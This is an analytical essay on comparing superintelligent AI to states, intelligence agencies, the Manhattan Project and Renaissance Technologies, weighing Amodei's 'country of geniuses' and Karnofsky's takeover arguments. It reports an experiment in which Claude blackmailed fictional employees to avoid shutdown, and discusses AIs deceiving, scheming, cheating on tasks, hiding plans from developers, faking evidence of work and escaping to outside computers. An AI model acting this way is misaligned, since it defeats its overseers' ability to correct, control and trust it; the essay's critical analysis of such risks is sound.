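# Comparing superintelligent AI to a combined state, industrial and financial institution: what the comparison shows and what it assumes

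## What does it mean to compare an AI with an institution?

Writers who want to convey what a very capable artificial intelligence could do often compare it with an institution. They ask the reader to picture an AI that does the work of an intelligence agency, a major engineering project or an investment firm, and does it faster than any human staff could. Different writers make these comparisons for different purposes. The *composite comparison* combines several of them by describing a single AI with the powers of a state, an industry and a financial institution.

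Each part of the comparison suggests a different ability. A state can keep its plans secret and use police, courts and armies to force people to do things. Industry can turn one working design into a hundred thousand copies, with the suppliers, plants and transport this requires. Finance raises money from many people and directs it to a few projects. These abilities support one another when combined, since money pays for factories, factories equip the state, and secrecy keeps rivals from reacting in time. But that combination is a further claim, because evidence that three kinds of institution each do their own job well is not evidence that one body could do all three.

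The same institutions also appear in a different comparison, which is easy to confuse with this one. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, likens the coming effort to build advanced AI to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the atomic bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on security at American AI companies, describes growing calls for a government project of that kind. In that comparison the institution builds the AI, whereas in the composite comparison the AI itself is supposed to resemble the institution.

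### Superintelligence and its three forms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. An early definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Bostrom left open whether it would be one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a similar definition, and Yorick Wilks (2019), a computer scientist critical of the book, notes that Bostrom concedes its vagueness. The definition ranks the AI above a person but doesn't indicate how much it would get done, which helps to explain why people compare it with institutions.

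Bostrom did not count institutions as superintelligent, though some writers hold that companies already are. He granted that a company or the scientific community can do things no individual can. But he argued that neither is an intellect and that both do much worse than a single brain in many fields; for example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

In the 2014 book he distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises:

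- **Speed.** The system does what a human mind does, only faster. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts a figure on this. Its authors allow a thousand transistor operations for every firing of a neuron, and still find that an AI on today's chips could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. A year's thinking would then take about 53 minutes. The supplement offers the figure as an illustration of what physics allows and makes no prediction about what simulating a neuron would cost.
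- **Collective.** Many smaller intellects interact. Such a system does best at tasks that break into pieces which can proceed side by side, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.
- **Quality.** The system does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans do work that other animals cannot.

An institution illustrates the collective form of superintelligence, but only loosely, because Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for systems far more powerful than any present human group. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, gives the example of a corporation that can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because people can split such work into human-sized pieces. The same corporation could not write an operating system in one minute, however many programmers it hired, or play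 great chess at one second per move. Ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity in Einstein's place.

An AI that resembled real institutions in speed would be slow. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies and governments move slowly compared with the people in them. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react as quickly as any individual could, but the company may have taken months or years to work out the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. So a writer who describes an AI as "like an agency, but much faster" takes only the collective form from the agency, and must support the claim about speed with facts about computers.

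Comparing an AI to an agency leaves out what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, the possibility that an AI could be qualitatively smarter than people. An agency full of able officers may have a great many ideas, but they are the kind that able officers have, so the comparison may understate a superintelligence. It may also overstate one, since an agency comes with buildings, legal powers and trained staff, and an AI has none of these until someone supplies them or it acquires them. Bostrom also argues that speed, collective and quality superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually produce the others. On that view, an AI that began as something like a large organisation need not remain one.

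The idea that institutions are artificial beings is much older than the computer. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes called the state "an artificial man", larger and stronger than a natural one. He compared reward and punishment to its nerves, its members' wealth to its strength, its counsellors to its memory, and civil war to its death.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener extended the idea from the state to organisations in general. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood". He warned that people who hand their decisions to a machine, whether it is made of metal or of human beings, will not get the right answers unless they ask the right questions.

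### How an argument from analogy works

Hobbes and Wiener explained the institution by comparing it to something more familiar, a body or a machine. The modern comparison uses the institution as the familiar case to explain the AI, but the logic is the same. Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. A copy of an AI model is one running session of it, and many copies can run at once. Comparing the AI to an intelligence agency therefore depends on whether copies relate to the whole AI as officers relate to the agency, even if a copy does not resemble an officer.

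In the 1960s the philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the properties in any such comparison into three groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them with the model of a gas as a collection of billiard balls. The *positive analogy* consists of the properties that balls and molecules share, such as mass. The *negative analogy* consists of those they do not share, such as colour, which only the balls have. The *neutral analogy* covers whatever nobody has yet been able to put in either group, such as whether two molecules scatter off each other with the same cross section as two billiard balls.

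To argue from analogy is to pick one property from the neutral group and conclude that the less familiar thing has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the form: a source resembles a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature or one like it. The conclusion can be false even if the premises are true.

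Counting similarities does not work as a way to judge these arguments. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical structure as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so. Even relevant similarities can mislead. John Norton recalls in *The Material Theory of Induction* that heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid does, and that scientists who pursued this similarity concluded that heat is a substance whose total amount never changes. By the mid-nineteenth century, Joule and others had shown that this was wrong, because heat converts into work.

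Hesse's remedy was to examine causes within each case as well as likenesses between the two. In the source, the feature under discussion should be causally related to the properties that the two cases share, and the source's essential properties and causes must not be among the known differences. The argument is weak or fails outright if some difference would tend to prevent the result in the target. Norton doubts that this or any other general template can separate good analogies from bad ones, since the fluid theory of heat had a respectable causal explanation. For him, an analogical inference is only as good as some particular fact about the case, which investigators have to find. On either view, someone who argues from institutions to AI has to identify what produces the result in the institution, then look for that cause, or a substitute for it, in the AI.

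How much of this a comparison needs depends on its purpose. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* (Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn, 2021) distinguishes didactic, argumentative and heuristic functions of analogy, and all three occur in writing about AI.

When the comparison is used to teach, it helps readers picture a scale. One example is "as much analysis in a day as an agency produces in a year". The phrase "country of geniuses", from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, works partly in this way. Support for the claimed scale has to come from elsewhere, such as a calculation about transistors.

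In the argumentative use, a writer infers a conclusion from the comparison. Benjamin Franklin's reasoning about lightning in 1749 is a good example of doing this modestly. He listed twelve ways in which lightning agreed with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. The fluid was attracted by points, and he thought lightning probably was too, so he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." The philosopher Paul Bartha holds that an analogy can at most make a hypothesis plausible enough to deserve a test. Hesse thought that some analogies could also confirm a hypothesis.

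Used heuristically, an analogy generates questions, and the neutral analogy serves as a list of things to find out. A negative answer can be as useful as a positive one. Niels Bohr's model of the atom fitted hydrogen, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its neutral analogies turned out negative for atoms with more than one electron. An analogy also steers people towards some questions and away from others. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the spectra of light for musical harmonics, which quantum theory later showed was the wrong thing to look for. Someone who compares an AI to an intelligence agency will ask the AI's developers about secrets, loyalty and budgets, but may not think to ask what happens when an organisation can duplicate its whole staff overnight.

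Most of the trouble comes when a reader takes an illustration for an inference.

### A worked example: keeping a secret

In the argument "an agency can keep a secret, so an AI could", the source is an intelligence agency and the target is a superintelligent AI with a plan it wants to hide from its developers. Hesse's method is to set the two side by side.

| | Intelligence agency | Superintelligent AI |
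|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Holds information that outsiders want | The same |
| | Has many workers who pass messages to one another | Has many copies that can do so |
| | Can give outsiders a false account of its work | The same |
| Negative analogy | Controls its own buildings, networks and files | Starts out on computers that a company controls |
| | Has the law on its side when it stays silent | Has no legal right to withhold anything from its developer |
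| | Nobody can duplicate it and question the duplicate | Its developer can |
| Neutral analogy | Can divide a secret so that few people know all of it | Could its copies carry out a plan that hardly any of them sees whole? |
| | Most members stay loyal | Would all the copies want the same thing? |
| Inference | Keeps an operation secret for years | Could keep its plan secret |

The shared properties do not explain why the agency keeps its secrets. Plenty of bodies hold interesting information, employ many people and can lie, yet still leak constantly. An agency keeps secrets by vetting people before it tells them anything, and then telling each officer only what that officer needs to know. The law threatens them with prison if they talk. The agency also controls the rooms and networks where the information sits, so an outsider needs a spy or a court order to get in.

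Agencies vet their staff, and leakers face prison, because people have consciences, grievances and friends in the press that can lead them to leak. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists a large store of documents from the US National Security Agency. If the copies of an AI all have the same aims, there may be no copy that would leak as Snowden did, and this is the best reason for thinking that the AI would keep secrets better than an agency does. But a line of questioning that gets one copy to reveal the plan will probably work on the others, whereas an agency's officers have different weaknesses.

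The argument runs into difficulty over control of the premises. The company that runs the AI can record everything it writes, stop it, restart it from an earlier point, and put the same question to it a thousand times under slightly different conditions. No investigator has been able to do that to an agency. This is the kind of difference Hesse warned about, because it tends to prevent the result. But it does so only while the company uses its power. An AI that produced more text than anyone could check, or that got a copy of itself onto computers elsewhere, would gain much of the privacy an agency has.

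Outsiders also complicate the comparison. *America's Superintelligence Project* judges that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. That judgement is about the companies' secrets, not an AI's, but a foreign service that stole a model could also question it, and the same poor security might help an AI escape.

Some people make a stronger version of the argument, that if an agency whose staff gossip can keep a secret, then software surely can. This assumes that the human staff are the agency's main handicap and that the AI would keep all of the agency's advantages. The first assumption is reasonable, but the second is false for any AI whose developer controls its hardware and examines what it does.

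The premise is also hard to check. Historians know only about the secrets that came out, through a leak or because a government eventually opened its files. They cannot count the ones that never came out, so nobody can say how often agencies keep their secrets.

The agency example supports only a fairly weak conclusion. It answers the objection that an undertaking with thousands of workers could never stay hidden, because some have stayed hidden for years. It doesn't show how likely an AI would be to manage the same. That depends on whether developers can detect a concealed plan in what the system writes and computes, which they can only find out by testing AI systems.

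## What does the “country of geniuses” comparison claim?

Dario Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" compares an AI with something much larger than an intelligence agency. It began as the summary of a definition. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 about the good that AI could do, avoided the usual term "artificial general intelligence" and wrote instead of "powerful AI", which he defined by six properties:

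1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
2. It has every channel that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions.
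3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, asking for clarification as a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new ones for itself.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the outside world may hold them up.
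6. Each copy can work on its own task, or all of them can work together "in the same way humans would collaborate", perhaps with some groups trained further for particular jobs.

Most of this description would also fit one brilliant employee who works from home. The AI resembles a population only because there are many copies of it and they can collaborate.

The clause about collaboration is vague, because humans collaborate in very different ways. Two people in an office can settle things by talking. A million people need managers, contracts, wages and courts to work together, and they lose time, information and effort to all of these. If the copies collaborate as a million people do, they will have similar losses. If they do much better, human collaboration is the wrong model, and something else has to explain their success. The clause also doesn't specify who decides that the copies should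 work together, or on what, and the definition includes no government, treasury, territory or law.

The hopeful argument in Amodei's 2024 essay hardly depends on coordination between the copies. He argued that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten or more times the present rate. The same scientists often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so different people can pursue them at once. Copies could do much of this work with little communication, as separate laboratories do now, provided that they didn't all pick the same project.

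### A new country in 2027

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei repeated the definition and asked readers to suppose that a literal country of geniuses appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. It has perhaps 50 million people, slightly more than Spain, and every one of them is much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. They take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. The reader is the national security adviser of a major state and has to decide what to worry about. Amodei thinks a competent official would probably call the country the most serious national security threat in a century, and possibly ever.

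He lists five worries. The right-hand column below adds the kind of country assumed in each, because a country that wants to conquer its neighbours is very different from one that hires its people out.

| Worry | What the adviser asks | Kind of country |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | What does the country want, and could it dominate the world by force? | A sovereign state with its own intentions |
| Misuse for destruction | Could terrorists use some of its people to do far more damage? | A "country of mercenaries" that follows instructions |
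| Misuse for seizing power | Could a dictator or company that built and controls it use it to dominate everyone else? | A possession |
| Economic disruption | Could it cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth even if it is peaceful? | A trading partner |
| Indirect effects | Could the rapid changes that its technology brings destabilise the world? | Any of these |

Amodei calls the geniuses "mercenaries", which is an odd word because a real mercenary may change sides for more money, whereas these geniuses obey whoever rents them. He argues that the people who could release a plague, such as trained virologists, seldom want to, and that the disturbed loners who might want to do so lack the skill and discipline. A rented genius would give the loner the virologist's skill. This is a serious argument, but it requires only one genius per customer, so it does not depend on there being 50 million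 of them.

The worry about dictators depends on a difference between the AI and a real country, whose people can refuse orders. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and Amodei observes that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. An autocrat served by AI wouldn't face those limits. In Hesse's terms, this difference is part of the negative analogy.

By June 2026, Amodei was describing the country as a workforce. *Policy on the AI Exponential* imagines 100 million geniuses and assigns them in blocks of 10 million to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. Countries don't usually allocate their citizens this way outside a total war. In the essay, the nation that possesses the AI decides what the geniuses work on. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook for the AI age* describes AI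 in the essay as a strategic weapon that nation-states wield. The January version had already led some readers to think of states. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed the thought experiment under the label "AI with nation-state power".

### The takeover argument

Amodei's boldest claim in the January essay comes from his worry about autonomy. He writes that the country could divide its efforts among software, cyber operations, research on physical technologies, relationship building and statecraft. If it chose to, it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", by force or by influence. He reasons that people have worried about human countries such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union doing this, so it stands to reason that a much smarter country could do it too.

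He does not set the argument out in steps. Written in full it needs something like the following premises, with the origin of each in brackets:

1. Millions of copies exist, each more capable than the most capable people. (Definition)
2. They work much faster than people. (Definition)
3. They can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including directing people and operating machines. (Definition)
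4. They can work together on one project. (Definition)
5. They have a government, which decides for all of them and which they obey. ("Country")
6. That government has a common policy towards the outside world and assigns copies to it. ("Country")
7. They have a shared treasury of money, computers and equipment to spend on the policy. ("Country")
8. Human countries with these things have threatened to dominate the world, and a more capable country could do so too. (History)
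9. The government chooses to take over. (Neither; Amodei leaves it open)

The conclusion is that the copies would have a fairly good chance of succeeding.

The largest gap in the comparison is between being able to work together and having a government. Spain has a foreign policy because it has ministries, taxes and an army. Millions of AI copies working for thousands of different customers look more like the world's doctors, who often work together but have no foreign policy.

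Amodei does offer a possible substitute for a government in his reply to people who expect many AIs to keep one another in check. He argues that the systems could all go wrong in the same way, because AI companies use similar training methods and most systems may derive from a very small number of base models. The copies would then have similar aims without anyone commanding them. But similar aims alone would not make them act together, because each copy could wait for another to begin, just as fifty million people who all want to overthrow their government can each wait for someone else to start.

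Unlike a state, which taxes its people and owns land, the copies would also start with no revenue or property. Amodei answers the objection that the geniuses have no bodies by suggesting that they could take control of self-driving cars, build a fleet of robots, or pay people to act for them. But they would need money to pay people and factories to build robots, and the company that runs the copies, or the police, might stop them before they had either.

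The historical precedents, Germany and the Soviet Union, frightened other countries because they had large armies, heavy industry and governments willing to use both. Their citizens were no cleverer than anyone else's. So the danger came from properties the AI doesn't start with, not from intelligence, the property that sets it apart. That makes the analogy weak by Hesse's standard. It can support Amodei's modest wording, that such a takeover is "possible", but supporting "a fairly good shot" also requires an account of how the AI would turn its intelligence into armies or influence.

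### "If it chose to"

Amodei immediately calls the comparison imperfect because the geniuses could have an extremely wide range of motives, from complete obedience to something "strange and alien". He also calls the words "if it chose to" the key question, so he does not conclude that the AI would be hostile just because some countries are.

Amodei rejects two simple answers. One is that an AI takeover can't happen, because developers train AI models to do what humans ask, and nobody expects a robot vacuum cleaner to turn on its owner. He replies that models already behave in ways their developers did not intend, including deception, scheming and cheating on tasks. In one laboratory experiment, when researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown.

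Amodei thinks there is a real risk that AI will behave destructively, but he denies that anyone can show from first principles that this is inevitable or even probable. Others argue that a capable AI will inevitably seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof, partly because they assume an AI with one narrow goal. In his view, training produces many kinds of strange behaviour. Some of it will be coherent and persistent, and some of that may be destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious AIs of science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat all the other players.

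Amodei asks whether the country would choose to take over, then carefully examines a different question, which is how likely "our AI models" are to behave that way. His evidence is about a model's character, which researchers observe in experiments on individual copies. A country's choices also depend on how it makes decisions. States have gone to war, or stayed out of one, against the wishes of many of their citizens. The two questions have the same answer only if all the copies share a character and act on it together.

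Amodei also acknowledges that a small fraction of the copies might go wrong and still overcome the rest, if attack is easier than defence. The threat would then come from a faction, and the adviser could learn little about its strength from the figure of 50 million.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar argument in 2022 that did not require the AIs to be geniuses. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he briefly restated Bostrom's case that a superintelligence could out-plan and out-invent humanity, then set it aside. He assumed only that AIs could do what a person can do from a computer, and argued that they could defeat humanity by outnumbering people and gathering more resources.

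The numbers are based on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation it would take to train such an AI and to run it. Training takes far more than running one copy for a year. If training takes *C* units of computation and one copy uses *c* units in a year, the computation used for training could instead run *C/c* copies for a year. Karnofsky assumed the AI would arrive around 2036 and estimated several hundred million copies. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The last comparison implies 250 to 500 million copies, since about five billion people are of working age.

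He treats this as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and they could research how to run more copies on the same machines, so there might soon be billions of them. He asks readers to imagine an equally large population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

Karnofsky is more explicit than Amodei about what holds this population together. He assumes that the AIs, for whatever reason, "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He also describes how they might get something like a territory and a treasury. They could recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises, and have them rent servers and buy property. Or they could stay on a company's computers and fake evidence that they were doing its work. Karnofsky calls these scenarios speculative, but they describe steps that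 the word "country" leaves out.

The argument leaves out most of the political setting. Governments last for decades even though the people they rule always outnumber them, so numbers alone are a poor guide to who will prevail. Hundreds of millions of copies would exist only if the owner of the computers decided to run them. They would start out inside companies and subject to laws, in a world of rival governments with their own AIs.

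To the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, creating a balance of power, Karnofsky replies, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." This follows from his premise that all the AIs are on one side. If half of the copies stayed loyal to their owners, the total would no longer determine the outcome. He also compares the AIs to a population that avoids hopeless uprisings until it sees a chance to act together. Many populations with good reason to revolt have never got that chance, which suggests that coordination matters more than numbers.

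### Does a country understate such an AI, or overstate it?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the comparison understates the danger. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that the country could obviously take over, but that this "buries the lede" because the country would immediately start building better AI, and would soon solve robotics and get more out of its computers. He therefore sees little point in asking what a fixed population of geniuses would do over several years.

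Mowshowitz also doubts that AIs would keep one another in check as people do. People maintain some balance of power because each person can be in only one place, has limited abilities, cooperates unreliably and eventually dies. Most of these limits don't apply to copies of one model, and he expects the copies to be "essentially perfectly coordinated". Even the peaceful trading partner alarms him, because he thinks it would gain control of a growing share of the world's resources by doing business.

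Mowshowitz's point about self-improvement is a good one, and Amodei's own evidence supports it. Amodei reports in the January essay that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and that one generation of AI might build the next by itself within a year or two. Yet the country in his thought experiment stays at 50 million people of the same ability. The claim about perfect coordination has much less support. Mowshowitz infers it from the copies being alike and good at reasoning about one another's decisions, and he cites no test of it.

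A related dispute concerns how clever the geniuses are. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Amodei expects far less from his country of geniuses than a vastly superhuman intelligence could achieve. Commenters objected that such a country is already superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. Much of this disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. The country is a good example of speed and collective superintelligence, whereas the post is concerned with quality superintelligence, which a crowd of human-like geniuses might never reach.

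Amodei's comparison stops at geniuses for a reason he gave in an interview with the journalist Ross Douthat, which a commenter on the post quotes. He doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses, because experiments and laws limit how fast anything can happen. Another commenter replied that people differ greatly in ability even though their brains all weigh about three pounds and use about 20 watts, so the point of diminishing returns should be far away. That is some reason to think much greater intelligence is possible, but it is weaker evidence about how much more such an intelligence would get done.

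Nate Hagens, who writes about energy and ecology, accepts the phrase "country of geniuses" as a way to convey scale but objects that a country also has a "metabolism" (*A Country of Geniuses*, 2026). He points out that a datacentre is a physical machine made of chips, copper and cooling systems. It needs water, concrete and transmission lines, and a shortage of grid capacity or a refused permit can delay it. He questions whether the economic growth of 10 to 20% a year that Amodei thinks possible is physically achievable.

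Hagens, who says he is no expert on AI, does not estimate how many copies the available energy could support. His objection is weak against the first few million copies, because Amodei counts the copies that could run on the computers that trained the model, which are already built and connected to the grid. It is stronger against the growth Karnofsky describes, from hundreds of millions of copies to billions, which would need new chips and power stations, or large gains in efficiency.

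Hagens also thinks Amodei neglects institutions. Courts, regulators and government purchasing rules influence who uses an AI and for what. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025) had raised a similar point about the first essay, asking what America or any other country would need to enjoy the benefits as quickly as Amodei imagined. Unlike a real country, which makes its own laws and usually controls its own power supply, the country in the datacentre relies on outsiders for both. They could cut off its electricity unless it had first obtained protected premises of the kind Karnofsky describes.

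## What do the intelligence agency, the large project and the investment firm each add?

Comparing an AI to an intelligence agency, a large engineering project or an investment firm gives a clearer idea of what the AI would be good at than comparing it to a country, because countries do many things and do some of them badly. An agency learns what other people want to hide, a project turns a scientific idea into something that works, and an investment firm makes money from predictions. These institutions also have long public records, which show what they achieved and how much help they needed.

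### The intelligence agency

An intelligence agency collects scattered information, much of it deliberately hidden, and tries to work out what it means in time to act. American agencies did this well in 1962. On 14 October, a U-2 spy plane flew over western Cuba and took 928 photographs in about six minutes. Analysts in Washington examined the film the next day and recognised launch sites for Soviet missiles that could carry nuclear warheads as far as Washington. President Kennedy learned of the sites on the morning of 16 October, which gave him almost a week to choose a response before he told the public.

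The analysts depended on much that they hadn't produced themselves. They recognised the missiles partly because they had the technical manual, which came from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel whom the CIA ran jointly with Britain's MI6. The plane existed because the CIA had the money and the legal freedom to buy it quickly. The agency's director may spend funds without the usual public accounting. In February 1955 Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 project for the CIA, posted a cheque for $1.25 million to the home of the plane's designer so that work could continue before anyone had signed the formal contract. The flight also needed the president's approval.

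The agencies had also been wrong a month earlier. On 19 September they judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba, because it had never placed any outside its own territory and the risk seemed too great. They had reasoned intelligently, but it took a photograph to show they were wrong. Even after finding the missiles, they thought about 10,000 Soviet troops were on the island, when there were more than 40,000.

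Forty years later, in October 2002, the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement for the president and Congress, about Iraq's weapons, which they had written in about three weeks. They expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, and said it had probably stocked at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents, and possibly 500. This time no photograph corrected the estimate. After the invasion, a team of more than a thousand people searched Iraq and found no such stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

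They had money, legal powers and allies. Their budget was $26.7 billion in 1998, the last figure published before the estimate. Much of the case about biological weapons came from Germany's intelligence service, which passed on about a hundred reports from an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball. The Germans would not let the CIA question him, and he later admitted that he had made his story up. The source that helped the analysts in 1962 had also come from an allied service.

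One advantage of an AI in this work is how much it could read. *On the referendum #31* (2019), a blog post on management and technology by Dominic Cummings, the former director of Britain's Vote Leave campaign, quotes an account from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of how analysts struggled to keep up with drone video. Before 2017, a team of analysts working around the clock could use only a fraction of the video from a single American drone. The Pentagon then set up Project Maven, which began with six people. Just over six months after its funding started, its software was picking out objects in drone footage. People had to label more than 150,000 images by hand to train the software.

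Reading faster would have done little to improve the estimate on Iraq, because the agencies' files included a hundred reports from one liar. An AI might have judged the evidence better, however. Experts at the Department of Energy had correctly argued that some aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for enriching uranium, were probably for rockets. The estimate printed their dissent, but the agencies gave it too little weight. A more capable reasoner could have avoided that mistake without any new source.

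### The large project

The Manhattan Project represents a different ability, which is getting a very large number of people and factories to produce one thing on time. Apollo, the American programme to land people on the Moon, is the other usual example. The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the United States began building in Texas but never finished, is a useful contrast because it also had excellent physicists, government money and a clear goal.

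| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Superconducting Super Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in dollars of the time | About $2 billion | About $25 billion | Estimate rose from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion; about $2 billion spent |
| Peak workforce | About 130,000 | About 400,000 | About 2,000 at the laboratory, plus contractors |
| Duration | 1942 to the first test in July 1945 | May 1961 to the first landing in July 1969 | Approved in 1987, cancelled in 1993 |
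| Result | Two types of working bomb | Six landings by 1972 | About 23 km of an 87 km tunnel |

Popular accounts of the Manhattan Project concentrate on the scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Cummings objects that they were a fairly small part of an operation spread over many sites, and the project's spending supports him. Los Alamos took about 4% of the money, while more than 80% went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the enriched uranium and the plutonium. The 4% understates the project's intellectual work, because the plants also required a great deal of thought. But even an AI that did all the project's thinking would have needed concrete, pipes and electricity, and somebody to build the plants.

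General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, could get these things because the country was at war and he had priority for scarce materials. When there was not enough copper for the magnets at Oak Ridge, the Treasury lent him more than 13,000 tonnes of silver instead. He could also rely on firms that already knew how to build on this scale. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. When the Army went looking for uranium, more than a thousand tonnes of rich ore from the Belgian Congo were already in a New York warehouse.

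Cummings concludes from General Groves's memoir that money was the least of the Manhattan Project's difficulties. An analyst had taken the project's cost, about 1% of a year's GDP, as the most that a country would spend on one AI experiment. Cummings replies that Groves would have got more money if he had needed it, and that theory, engineering and shortages of things other than money held the project back. This partly supports the comparison with AI, since a superintelligence could presumably solve problems of theory and engineering much faster than Groves's staff did. But solving those problems faster would not have supplied the 13,000 tonnes of silver the project used.

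Apollo drew on some 20,000 companies and universities, and at its peak in 1966 NASA received more than 4% of federal spending. Cummings gives much of the credit to George Mueller, who took over management of a struggling programme and brought in methods used to build nuclear missiles. Mueller decided to test all the stages of the Saturn V rocket together on its first flight, although the engineers had planned to add them one at a time. Cummings writes that after Mueller left in 1969, NASA became a normal organisation again and forgot his methods. Late in life, Mueller said that the procurement rules then in force would have made Apollo impossible except as a secret programme.

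Cummings is a polemicist on this subject and says little about NASA's budget, which fell to about 1% of federal spending by the mid-1970s. An agency that has lost three quarters of its share of the budget will achieve less whoever manages it. But if he is even partly right, "as capable as NASA" is ambiguous, because NASA could do things in 1969 that it could no longer do in 1979.

The United States did not need the Super Collider to defeat an enemy. Congress approved it during the Cold War and cancelled it in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when its estimated cost had more than doubled and members wanted to cut the deficit. Its managers made mistakes, but not obviously worse ones than those of the Manhattan Project, whose costs also soared. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime science, itemised about half a billion dollars in his report to President Roosevelt.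 That was a quarter of the eventual bill, and Roosevelt's government paid the rest.

### The investment firm

The investment firm adds a way to turn correct predictions into money, which can pay for almost anything else. Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician James Simons, had only about 300 employees, but no firm has a better record at this. According to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, its Medallion fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees between 1988 and 2018, and made more than $100 billion in trading profits.

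Medallion's computers look for slight patterns in prices and make huge numbers of trades on them. Robert Mercer, who later helped to run the firm, told a friend that it was right on about 50.75% of its trades. Such a small advantage can become reliable over many trades. If each trade wins or loses one dollar, with a 50.75% chance of winning, the average gain is 1.5 cents. Over 100 independent trades, the expected profit is $1.50, but luck typically moves the result by about $10 either way. Over a million such trades, the expected profit is $15,000 and luck typically moves the result by only about $1,000, so a loss is almost impossible.

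Real trades differ in size and are not fully independent, but the calculation shows why the firm is a poor model for the agency or the project. Kennedy's analysts had to be right about a single case, Cuba, and an advantage of 0.75 percentage points would have been useless to them.

Medallion needs busy markets, where it can trade constantly without moving prices much, and other traders willing to take the losing side. It also borrows from banks to make larger bets. These conditions limit its size. For many years the firm kept the fund at around $10 billion by paying out the profits, and it stopped managing outsiders' money in it. Reinvesting everything at 66% a year for thirty years would turn $20 million into about $80 trillion, roughly the value of all the world's listed shares in 2018, but a fund would run out of people to trade with long before it reached that size.

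Renaissance also runs much larger funds for outside investors, which hold their positions for longer. In 2020, when Medallion reportedly gained 76%, the largest of these funds lost about a fifth of its value. The firm could not match Medallion's results in larger funds, even with many of the same methods. An AI that traded as well as Medallion could become very rich, but Medallion's record is no reason to think that it could buy most of the world's assets.

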